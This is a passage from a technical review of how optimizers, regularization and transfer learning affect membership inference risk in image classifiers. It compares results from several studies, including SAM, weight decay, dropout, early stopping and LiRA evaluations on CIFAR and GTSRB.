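| SGD | 96.0% | 59.4% | 80.3% | 77.2% |
| SAM | 96.7% | 61.6% | 81.6% | 79.1% |
| ASAM | 96.7% | 61.4% | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| GSAM | 96.6% | 61.5% | 82.2% | 79.2% |

The three methods that seek flat minima gave nearly identical results. They did not always raise the risk on the tabular datasets. On Texas-100, for example, the neural-network attack was 59.8% accurate against SGD and 54.9% against GSAM.

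Sharp reduced the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than 17 points, at a cost of about four points of test accuracy. A standard curvature measure, the trace of the Hessian, confirmed that it found steeper minima on this dataset: 1,557, compared with 308 for SGD and 84 for SAM. It would be easy to conclude that sharpness protects members, but Sharp's objective is

L(w) − β max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + ε),

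which equals (1 − β) times the training loss minus β times the sharpness. With the β of 0.68 that Kim and colleagues used on the CIFAR datasets, training rewards sharpness about twice as strongly as it rewards a low loss. The network may simply have fitted its training images less closely, and incomplete fitting also went with much lower risk in the augmentation experiments. Training accuracy or average training loss would help separate the two explanations.

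Rescaling a network's layers can change its sharpness by any amount without changing its predictions. An attack that sees only outputs would work equally well before and after rescaling, so sharpness itself cannot be what exposes members to it. The difference in risk between optimizers must come from the predictions of the networks they train, and flatness is at most a sign that those predictions differ.

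### A study in which SAM lowered the risk

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, found that SAM protected members. They trained 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs with either SGD or SAM, keeping all other settings the same. They used LiRA with 20 shadow models to estimate each image's TPR and FPR at successive points in training.

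An image counted as highly vulnerable when its TPR was at least two thirds and its FPR was below one third. Between consecutive checkpoints, at most 2.7% of images with low TPR and FPR became highly vulnerable under SGD, and at most 0.9% under SAM. At the end of training, the SGD networks had many highly vulnerable images, while most images in the SAM networks had nearly equal TPR and FPR, so the attack could hardly tell whether the networks had trained on them.

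This conflicts directly with Kim and colleagues' results, and the measurements are less precise. Each of the 20 models had a one-half chance of being trained on a given image, so the TPR for one image comes from about ten models. The share of images that change group at a single checkpoint also depends heavily on the training settings. In Chen and colleagues' other experiments, the same network trained on CIFAR-10 with AdamW, another common optimizer, reached a peak of about 13%. That is five times the figure for SGD, a larger difference than the threefold one between SGD and SAM, yet they describe the effects of AdamW and SGD as similar. The final distributions of images are better evidence, but Chen and colleagues report no AUC, pooled TPR or test accuracy for SGD and SAM that could be compared with Kim and colleagues' figures.

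Both results could still be correct. Chen and colleagues used networks a quarter as wide as Kim and colleagues' and kept settings that may have suited SGD better. If SAM prevented a narrow network from fully fitting its hardest images, those images would be harder to identify as training data, whereas a wide network could fit them with either optimizer. This is a guess, but it is easy to test. If it is right, training accuracy should be lower with SAM than with SGD in the narrow network and about the same in the wide one.

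Tang (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, also reports that SAM strengthened resistance to membership inference, but the task was machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen images from a trained model. The attack checks whether any trace of those images remains. This result does not contradict Kim and colleagues, because an image's influence could be easy to remove from a network even if the image's membership is easy to infer beforehand.

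## Weight decay, dropout, early stopping and transfer learning

Shokri and colleagues and many later researchers recommended weight decay and dropout against membership inference, and most developers already use such techniques to improve accuracy. The best evidence that generalization techniques can protect members comes from weight decay, dropout, early stopping and transfer learning. But how much they protect depends on their settings, which developers usually choose for test accuracy.

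### How each technique changes confidence on members

A classifier that gets all its training images right can still lower its training loss by scaling up its raw scores. The photograph in the first section had scores of 4, 2 and 1, which gave "cat" a probability of 84%. Doubling the scores leaves the order of the classes unchanged but raises that probability to 98% and cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. Larger weights produce larger scores, so a penalty on large weights discourages this extra confidence. Training settles where increasing the weights further would add more to the penalty than it would take off the loss.

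Without dropout, a network might rely on three neurons that respond to an odd photograph's details to predict its label. At a dropout rate of 25%, all three are present in only about 42% of training steps, so the network has to spread the prediction over more neurons and usually fits the photograph less tightly.

Early stopping limits how many weight updates each image contributes to. Like weight decay and dropout, it protects training images mainly by lowering the model's confidence on them. Transfer learning can also protect them by raising the model's confidence on images outside the training set. A network pretrained on ImageNet already has features that separate most cats from most dogs, so it can become very confident about a training image that it would have classified almost as confidently without training on it.

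### Results with simple attacks

*On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş, 2020) tested eight regularization methods on small convolutional networks. It attacked the networks with the loss threshold from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* and with a classifier, based on the one in *ML-Leaks*, that learns to recognize members from all of the output probabilities. On the unregularized CIFAR-10 network, which had a test accuracy of 81.9%, the threshold attack had an advantage (TPR minus FPR) of 35.8% and the learned attack 18.5%.

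For each method, they looked for two settings: the most accurate one, and the one that best resisted the threshold attack while losing less than 15% of the original accuracy. All changes in the table are relative to the unregularized network. Spatial dropout switches off whole feature maps (the grids of values that convolutional filters produce) instead of single neurons.

| Method and setting | Test accuracy | Advantage, loss threshold | Advantage, learned attack |
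|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, most accurate | +1.0% | −17.0% | +35.7% |
| Weight decay, most protective | −13.3% | −81.3% | −92.4% |
| Dropout, most accurate | −1.9% | −8.7% | +3.2% |
| Dropout, most protective | −9.3% | −63.4% | −42.2% |
| Spatial dropout, most accurate | +0.6% | −20.4% | +23.2% |
| Spatial dropout, most protective | −12.9% | −92.2% | −89.2% |
| Early stopping, most accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
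| Early stopping, most protective | −13.9% | −84.1% | −72.4% |

Settings chosen for accuracy gave little protection. Weight decay and spatial dropout made both the network more accurate and the learned attack more successful, much as label smoothing does. The zeros for early stopping mean that the network was most accurate when it trained for all 30 epochs. Kaya and colleagues measured only average success, so their results provide little information about unusual images.

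Khalil and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 with a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, using attacks based on loss and entropy.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.97% | 87.91% | 60.27% |
| Early stopping | 99.97% | 87.93% | 60.21% |
| Weight decay, 0.0005 | 99.99% | 91.46% | 57.11% |
| Weight decay, 0.001 | 99.95% | 89.61% | 58.07% |
| Weight decay, 0.005 | 60.35% | 59.71% | 50.06% |
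| Weight decay, 0.0005, and 25% dropout | 99.85% | 91.78% | 56.00% |
| Weight decay, 0.0005, and 50% dropout | 91.97% | 84.89% | 53.61% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4.95 | 59.51% | 59.55% | 50.00% |

Moderate weight decay with 25% dropout gave the best test accuracy and reduced the attack's AUC by about four points, so better generalization came with lower average risk. The network still classified nearly every training image correctly. Much of the improvement may reflect the smaller gap between training and test accuracy. An attacker who labels every correctly classified image a training image would have an AUC of 56.0% against the undefended network and 54.3% against the one with weight decay of 0.0005. That 1.7-point difference is more than half of the measured fall from 60.27% to 57.11%.

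Differential privacy reduced the attack to guessing but lowered test accuracy by 28 points. Weight decay of 0.005 had almost the same effect on accuracy and AUC in half the training time, so we cannot tell from these attacks what the noise in private training adds. Only the private network has a guarantee against untried attacks. The loss of accuracy depends on the training recipe, since Hassanpour and colleagues' private CIFAR-10 network reached 81% at ε = 8.

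### Why early stopping often comes too late

Early stopping cut the DenseNet's training time by 43% but gave almost no protection against membership inference, because the selected network had already fitted 99.97% of its training images. On the Purchase100 shopping records, where the selected network had a training accuracy of 96.9%, early stopping lowered the attack's AUC from 57.3% to 55.1% and raised test accuracy by two points.

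Rahmani and colleagues show how this happens. They saved a ResNet-18 at six points during training and attacked each version with LiRA.

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.3% | 17.7 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 72.3% | 21.3 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 24.2 | 8.31% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 75.7% | 24.1 | 14.63% |
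| 6 | 100% | 76.8% | 23.2 | 18.28% |

Test accuracy rises at every checkpoint, so a rule that keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy would probably choose the last one, which is also the most vulnerable to membership inference. Stopping at the second checkpoint would make the attack little better than random guessing, but the network would be 8.5 points less accurate.

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that a larger accuracy gap makes the attack easier, which fits their first four checkpoints but not the last two. Between checkpoints 4 and 6, the gap shrank by a point while TPR more than doubled, as the network fitted the last 2.6% of its training images and probably became more confident about the rest. If the shadow models were trained to the end, the low TPRs at the early checkpoints may understate the risk, because fully trained models are a poor approximation of a half-trained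 one.

Monitoring validation loss instead of accuracy would not reliably solve the problem. Jebreel and Sánchez, with Mona Khalil and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, stopped training after 20 epochs without improvement and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Their baseline CIFAR-10 network still had an average training loss of only 0.003. Its test loss was 0.227, compared with 0.254 for a more heavily regularized network that leaked far less. A developer choosing between the two by loss on new images would therefore have picked the one that leaked more.

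### Combined regularization against LiRA

The same study provides the strongest evidence against the idea that generalization techniques raise the risk, because it tests a strong attack on models with competitive accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 networks for each recipe and used each network as the target once and as a shadow model the rest of the time.

The baseline recipe used random cropping, flipping, cutout and weight decay of 0.0005. The combined recipe replaced cutout with rotation, colour jitter and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. It also doubled the weight decay and added 10% dropout. The transfer recipe started with an EfficientNet-V2 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for five epochs, using the same augmentations with stronger dropout and weight decay. GTSRB is a collection of photographed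 traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset and recipe | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | LiRA's AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 99.94% | 93.63% | 71.0 | 76.48% | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 98.78% | 94.09% | 1.88 | 65.76% | 2.72% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer | 98.70% | 97.00% | 1.36 | 56.57% | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 96.75% | 69.30% | 10.16 | 88.28% | 15.79% |
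| CIFAR-100, combined | 79.75% | 68.24% | 1.50 | 75.32% | 3.10% |
| CIFAR-100, transfer | 92.71% | 83.56% | 1.84 | 67.82% | 2.37% |
| GTSRB, baseline | 99.30% | 98.69% | 1.37 | 53.09% | 0.27% |
| GTSRB, transfer | 99.29% | 98.94% | 1.01 | 51.68% | 0.11% |

With the combined recipe on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by half a percentage point and the share of members that LiRA identified fell by almost three quarters. The average training loss rose from 0.003 to 0.135, which corresponds to a fall in the typical probability for a member's correct class from 99.7% to 87%. The network still classified nearly all members correctly.

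These figures slightly overstate the protection because they come from the version of LiRA that estimates a separate spread for each image. A version that uses one spread for all images worked better on the regularized CIFAR-10 networks, with an AUC of 68.26% and a TPR of 3.48%. When the better attack is used in each case, TPR fell about threefold instead of fourfold. CIFAR-100 also remained quite exposed. With the combined recipe, the attack's AUC was 75%, close to that for the unprotected CIFAR-10 network, and classification accuracy fell by a point.

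Jebreel and Sánchez treat GTSRB as the most realistic case because a developer would want a network that accurate before deploying it. They argue that the models most vulnerable to these attacks are the least suitable for sensitive uses. But traffic signs have standard designs, so most images have many close neighbours in the training set. A clinic's photographs of rare skin conditions would have fewer, and a network trained on them could be useful without reaching 99% accuracy.

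### Which parts of the recipe helped

The combined recipe changed several things at once. To separate their effects, Jebreel and Sánchez trained a narrower Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in 22 configurations and attacked each with the single-spread version of LiRA. The table shows some of these configurations. Unless noted, each row uses the baseline augmentations, weight decay of 0.0005 and no dropout.

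| Configuration | Training loss | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.008 | 26.1 | 93.8% | 5.93% |
| Weight decay of 0.00005 | 0.015 | 17.6 | 92.6% | 4.77% |
| Weight decay of 0.005 | 0.111 | 2.10 | 92.2% | 1.39% |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 0.237 | 1.38 | 89.3% | 0.54% |
| 10% dropout | 0.044 | 5.06 | 92.8% | 3.21% |
| 25% dropout | 0.078 | 3.07 | 92.2% | 2.24% |
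| 50% dropout | 0.172 | 1.75 | 90.0% | 1.01% |
| Rotation, jitter and CutMix instead of cutout | 0.180 | 1.59 | 93.7% | 1.87% |
| Same, with 10% dropout and weight decay of 0.001 | 0.213 | 1.42 | 93.2% | 1.21% |

Most of the protection came from augmentation. Replacing cutout with rotation, colour jitter and CutMix lowered TPR from 5.93% to 1.87% with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding dropout and stronger weight decay lowered it further, to 1.21%. CutMix may matter so much because it changes the labels as well as the images, so the network often trains on targets such as 70% cat and 30% lorry.

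Dropout on its own lowered both TPR and accuracy at every step. Weight decay had less consistent effects. Raising it from 0.00005 to 0.0005 improved test accuracy by 1.2 points, but LiRA also identified about a quarter more members. A standard generalization technique therefore raised both accuracy and risk, even in the study with the strongest evidence that such techniques reduce it. Jebreel and Sánchez describe the smaller penalty as insufficient regularization, although the network trained with it was less vulnerable to the attack.

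This happened because the network fitted its members more closely as weight decay rose, and its training loss fell by almost half. Weight decay can have this effect in networks with batch normalization, where shrinking a layer's weights barely changes its output. It then acts largely by changing how far each training step moves the network relative to the size of its weights, which can improve the fit to both training and test images. Only much stronger weight decay lowered confidence on members.

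### Transfer learning

Transfer learning gave the best accuracy and the lowest risk on every dataset where Jebreel and Sánchez tried it. The change of network explains little of this, because a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 95.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an attack TPR of 0.78%, compared with 94.1% and 2.72% for the same network trained from scratch with the combined recipe.

The results probably make transfer learning look better than it would on other kinds of images, because ImageNet, like CIFAR, consists of photographs of everyday objects and animals. Features learned from ImageNet fit pictures of cats and lorries better than they fit retinal scans, so a medical network may have to learn more from its own training images. The attack also measures exposure only for images used in the final training, not for those used in pretraining.

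### How much the loss ratio explains

The results suggest a way to reconcile these studies with those in which the risk rose. Techniques that lower the model's confidence on members reduce the risk, but techniques that improve accuracy while leaving members perfectly fitted may not. The loss ratio reflects confidence, so it is useful for testing this idea.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks with lower training loss tended to expose more members. The baseline augmentations and the set with CutMix gave test accuracies within a tenth of a point of each other, but the network with the lower training loss exposed three times as many members. Across all 22 configurations, training loss and TPR had a rank correlation of −0.95. The loss ratio predicts TPR about equally well because test loss varied little. It also predicts the odd result for weight decay, where the ratio rose along with the risk.

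Several other findings are consistent with this. Rahmani and colleagues' checkpoints became more vulnerable to membership inference as the models fitted the last few members, even though the accuracy gap was shrinking. In Hassanpour and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sequence, training accuracy rose by about 20 points as AUC increased. Sharpness-aware minimization raised both accuracy and risk in networks that probably fitted all their members under either optimizer.

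The explanation also accounts for the more optimistic results of an earlier study. In *Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought*, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with seven optimizers and a range of weight penalties and dropout rates. They found little difference in the attack's success and concluded that it depends on generalization, not on the particular technique. One of their networks resisted the attack without any regularization. But no network exceeded 94.3% training accuracy, and the unregularized one reached 90.8%, only half a point above its test accuracy. Because these networks had not fitted their training images closely, the study could not show what happens when a technique improves accuracy in a network that does fit them closely.

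Attack AUC does not always rise with the loss ratio or with confidence on members. On CIFAR-100, moving from the combined recipe to transfer learning made the network more confident on members and raised the loss ratio from 1.50 to 1.84, yet AUC fell by more than seven points. Label smoothing lowers confidence on members but can make them easier to detect. The ratio is also a poor guide across datasets, since the CIFAR-10 baseline had a ratio seven times that of the CIFAR-100 baseline but was less vulnerable to membership inference. A network can also have a ratio near 1 because it has learned almost nothing, as happened with weight decay of 0.05, where the ratio was 1.00 and the network classified only 19% of test images correctly.

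Jebreel and Sánchez report that LiRA's success clearly tends to rise with the ratio across 41 configurations, and these exceptions do not overturn that trend. The exceptions do show that LiRA's success depends on the network's confidence on images it wasn't trained on as well as its confidence on members. Regularization can narrow the difference between networks trained with and without an image by lowering confidence on members, and pretraining can narrow it by making the network nearly as confident about images it has never seen. On CIFAR-100, transfer learning cut the test loss from 1.20 to 0.62.

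The difference between test loss and training loss tracks the risk better in this case, falling from 0.40 to 0.28. But it also fell when weight decay rose from 0.00005 to 0.0005, even though the risk increased. A developer could watch both measures for a quick warning sign, but neither can replace running a membership inference attack.

### How certain an attacker could be

An outside attacker has to set the threshold from shadow models, and may face few members among the candidates. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore took the median threshold from the other 255 networks and calculated precision, the share of flagged images that really are members. If a share π of the candidates are members,

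precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The table gives the average precision on CIFAR-10 for an intended FPR of 0.001%, which allows less than one false alarm per network.

| Recipe | Spread in LiRA | Members flagged | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | for each image | 3.99% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Combined | for each image | 0.22% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
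| Combined | one for all | 0.64% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Transfer | for each image | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Transfer | one for all | 0.08% | 83.5% | 59.3% |

An attacker who wants to flag more people has to accept more mistakes. At an intended false positive rate of 0.1%, the single-spread attack flagged 3.5% of members with the combined recipe. Its precision, the share of flagged people who were members, was 79% if one candidate in ten was a member and 27% if one in a hundred was. With the transfer recipe, precision was 48% and 8%, respectively. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that many flagged people could plausibly deny having been in the training set.

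They attribute much of the loss of precision to thresholds that transfer badly between well-regularized networks. Their figures only partly support this. With the combined recipe and a separate spread for each image, the FPR averaged 0.033% with a standard deviation of 0.466 points. One network with an FPR of about 7.5% and 255 with an FPR near zero would produce almost the same numbers, so the threshold may have worked well nearly every time. With a single spread, the average FPR was 0.002%, the same as for the baseline, so precision fell because the attack found fewer members.

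Precision also depends heavily on the assumed share of members. One in a hundred may suit an attacker who tests strangers at random. An attacker who knows that an acquaintance attended the clinic in the right year starts with a much higher probability, and at 50% the single-spread attack on the combined recipe had a precision of 99.5%. Regularization reduced these confident identifications to about one member in 160, but they were still reliable.

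### What remains for the most exposed images

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr argue in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that researchers should judge a defence by how well it protects the most vulnerable training examples. They planted unusual examples, such as mislabelled images, in the training set and measured how well a strong attack detected them. In five case studies, earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage about tenfold. None of the five defences could compete with DP-SGD tuned for accuracy, even though this version of DP-SGD added too little noise to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

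By this standard, the evidence for ordinary regularization is incomplete. Jebreel and Sánchez measured TPR at very low FPRs, but they averaged it over all members and did not report whether the images most exposed under the baseline recipe were safer under the combined one. Long and colleagues' earlier test of weight decay suggests that some images can stay exposed. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos reviewed earlier attacks and acknowledged that outliers can be identifiable in networks that generalize well, but in their own experiments they measured only the attack's average accuracy.

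A network can also retain traces of its training images, or members, that existing attacks miss. Kaya and colleagues measured how much they had to alter an image before the network classified it with high confidence. Members usually needed smaller changes. In the unregularized CIFAR-10 network, this distance was on average 55% shorter for members than for non-members. Strong weight decay reduced the loss-threshold attack's advantage to 6.7%, but members' distances were still 20% shorter. With strong random cropping, they were only 4% shorter. On a simpler dataset, the difference persisted under weak differential privacy and shrank once ε fell below about 2. Measuring these distances requires access to the weights, and Kaya and colleagues did not turn them into an attack. Future attacks could exploit the difference, but these results don't measure present risk.

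In *Decoupling Generalizability and Membership Privacy Risks in Neural Networks*, Fang and Kim (2026) tried to remove such traces without losing accuracy. They trained one network on a whole dataset and another on half of it, then compared the two networks' internal outputs layer by layer. If a layer retained nothing specific to its training images, its outputs in the two networks should differ by the same amount whether both networks or only one had trained on an image. In ResNets, this amount differed between the two groups of images only in the last of four stages.

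One approach is to freeze the earlier layers, reset the later ones and retrain those with a defence against membership inference. One such defence, RelaxLoss, keeps the training loss from approaching zero. Applying it to the whole network lowered test accuracy on a 200-class image collection from 54.6% to 47.6%. Retraining only the later layers preserved more accuracy at a similar level of risk, but retraining only the final classification layer did not protect the training images enough.

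Fang and Kim conclude that generalization and privacy risk are separable. The separation is incomplete because the last stage of their ResNets still improved accuracy on new images, though by less than earlier stages did. Their attacks also used thresholds or a learned classifier, and both tend to miss memorized images. A few unusual photographs could leave traces in the earlier layers without visibly changing the distribution over thousands of images.

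Transfer learning offers a related form of separation, since most of the network learns from other people's data. Tobaben and colleagues studied how far this protects single images, starting with a simplified classifier that compares an image x with the average of the S training images in its class. Adding x to the training set moves that average by roughly (x − m)/S, where m is the true centre of the class. The random choice of the other images makes the classifier's score for x vary by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The ratio of the two, which determines how well LiRA works, is

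⟨x, x − m⟩ / √(S · xᵀΣx),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and Σ describes the variation within the class. Images far from the centre tend to have a larger ratio and be more exposed. For every image, the ratio halves when the class has four times as many training images, and TPR minus FPR halves with it.

Tobaben and colleagues then trained the last layer of a pretrained network to sort tissue scans into two classes. As the training set grew, average risk and the risk at high percentiles of vulnerability both fell at about the predicted rate. The risk for the most vulnerable image fell much more slowly, with four times as much data reducing its TPR minus FPR by only about 31%.

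They extrapolated these trends to estimate how many images per class would reduce the attack's success to the maximum that differential privacy with ε = 1 allows. At an FPR of 10%, this would take about 160 images per class for the average image and about seven million for the most exposed one.
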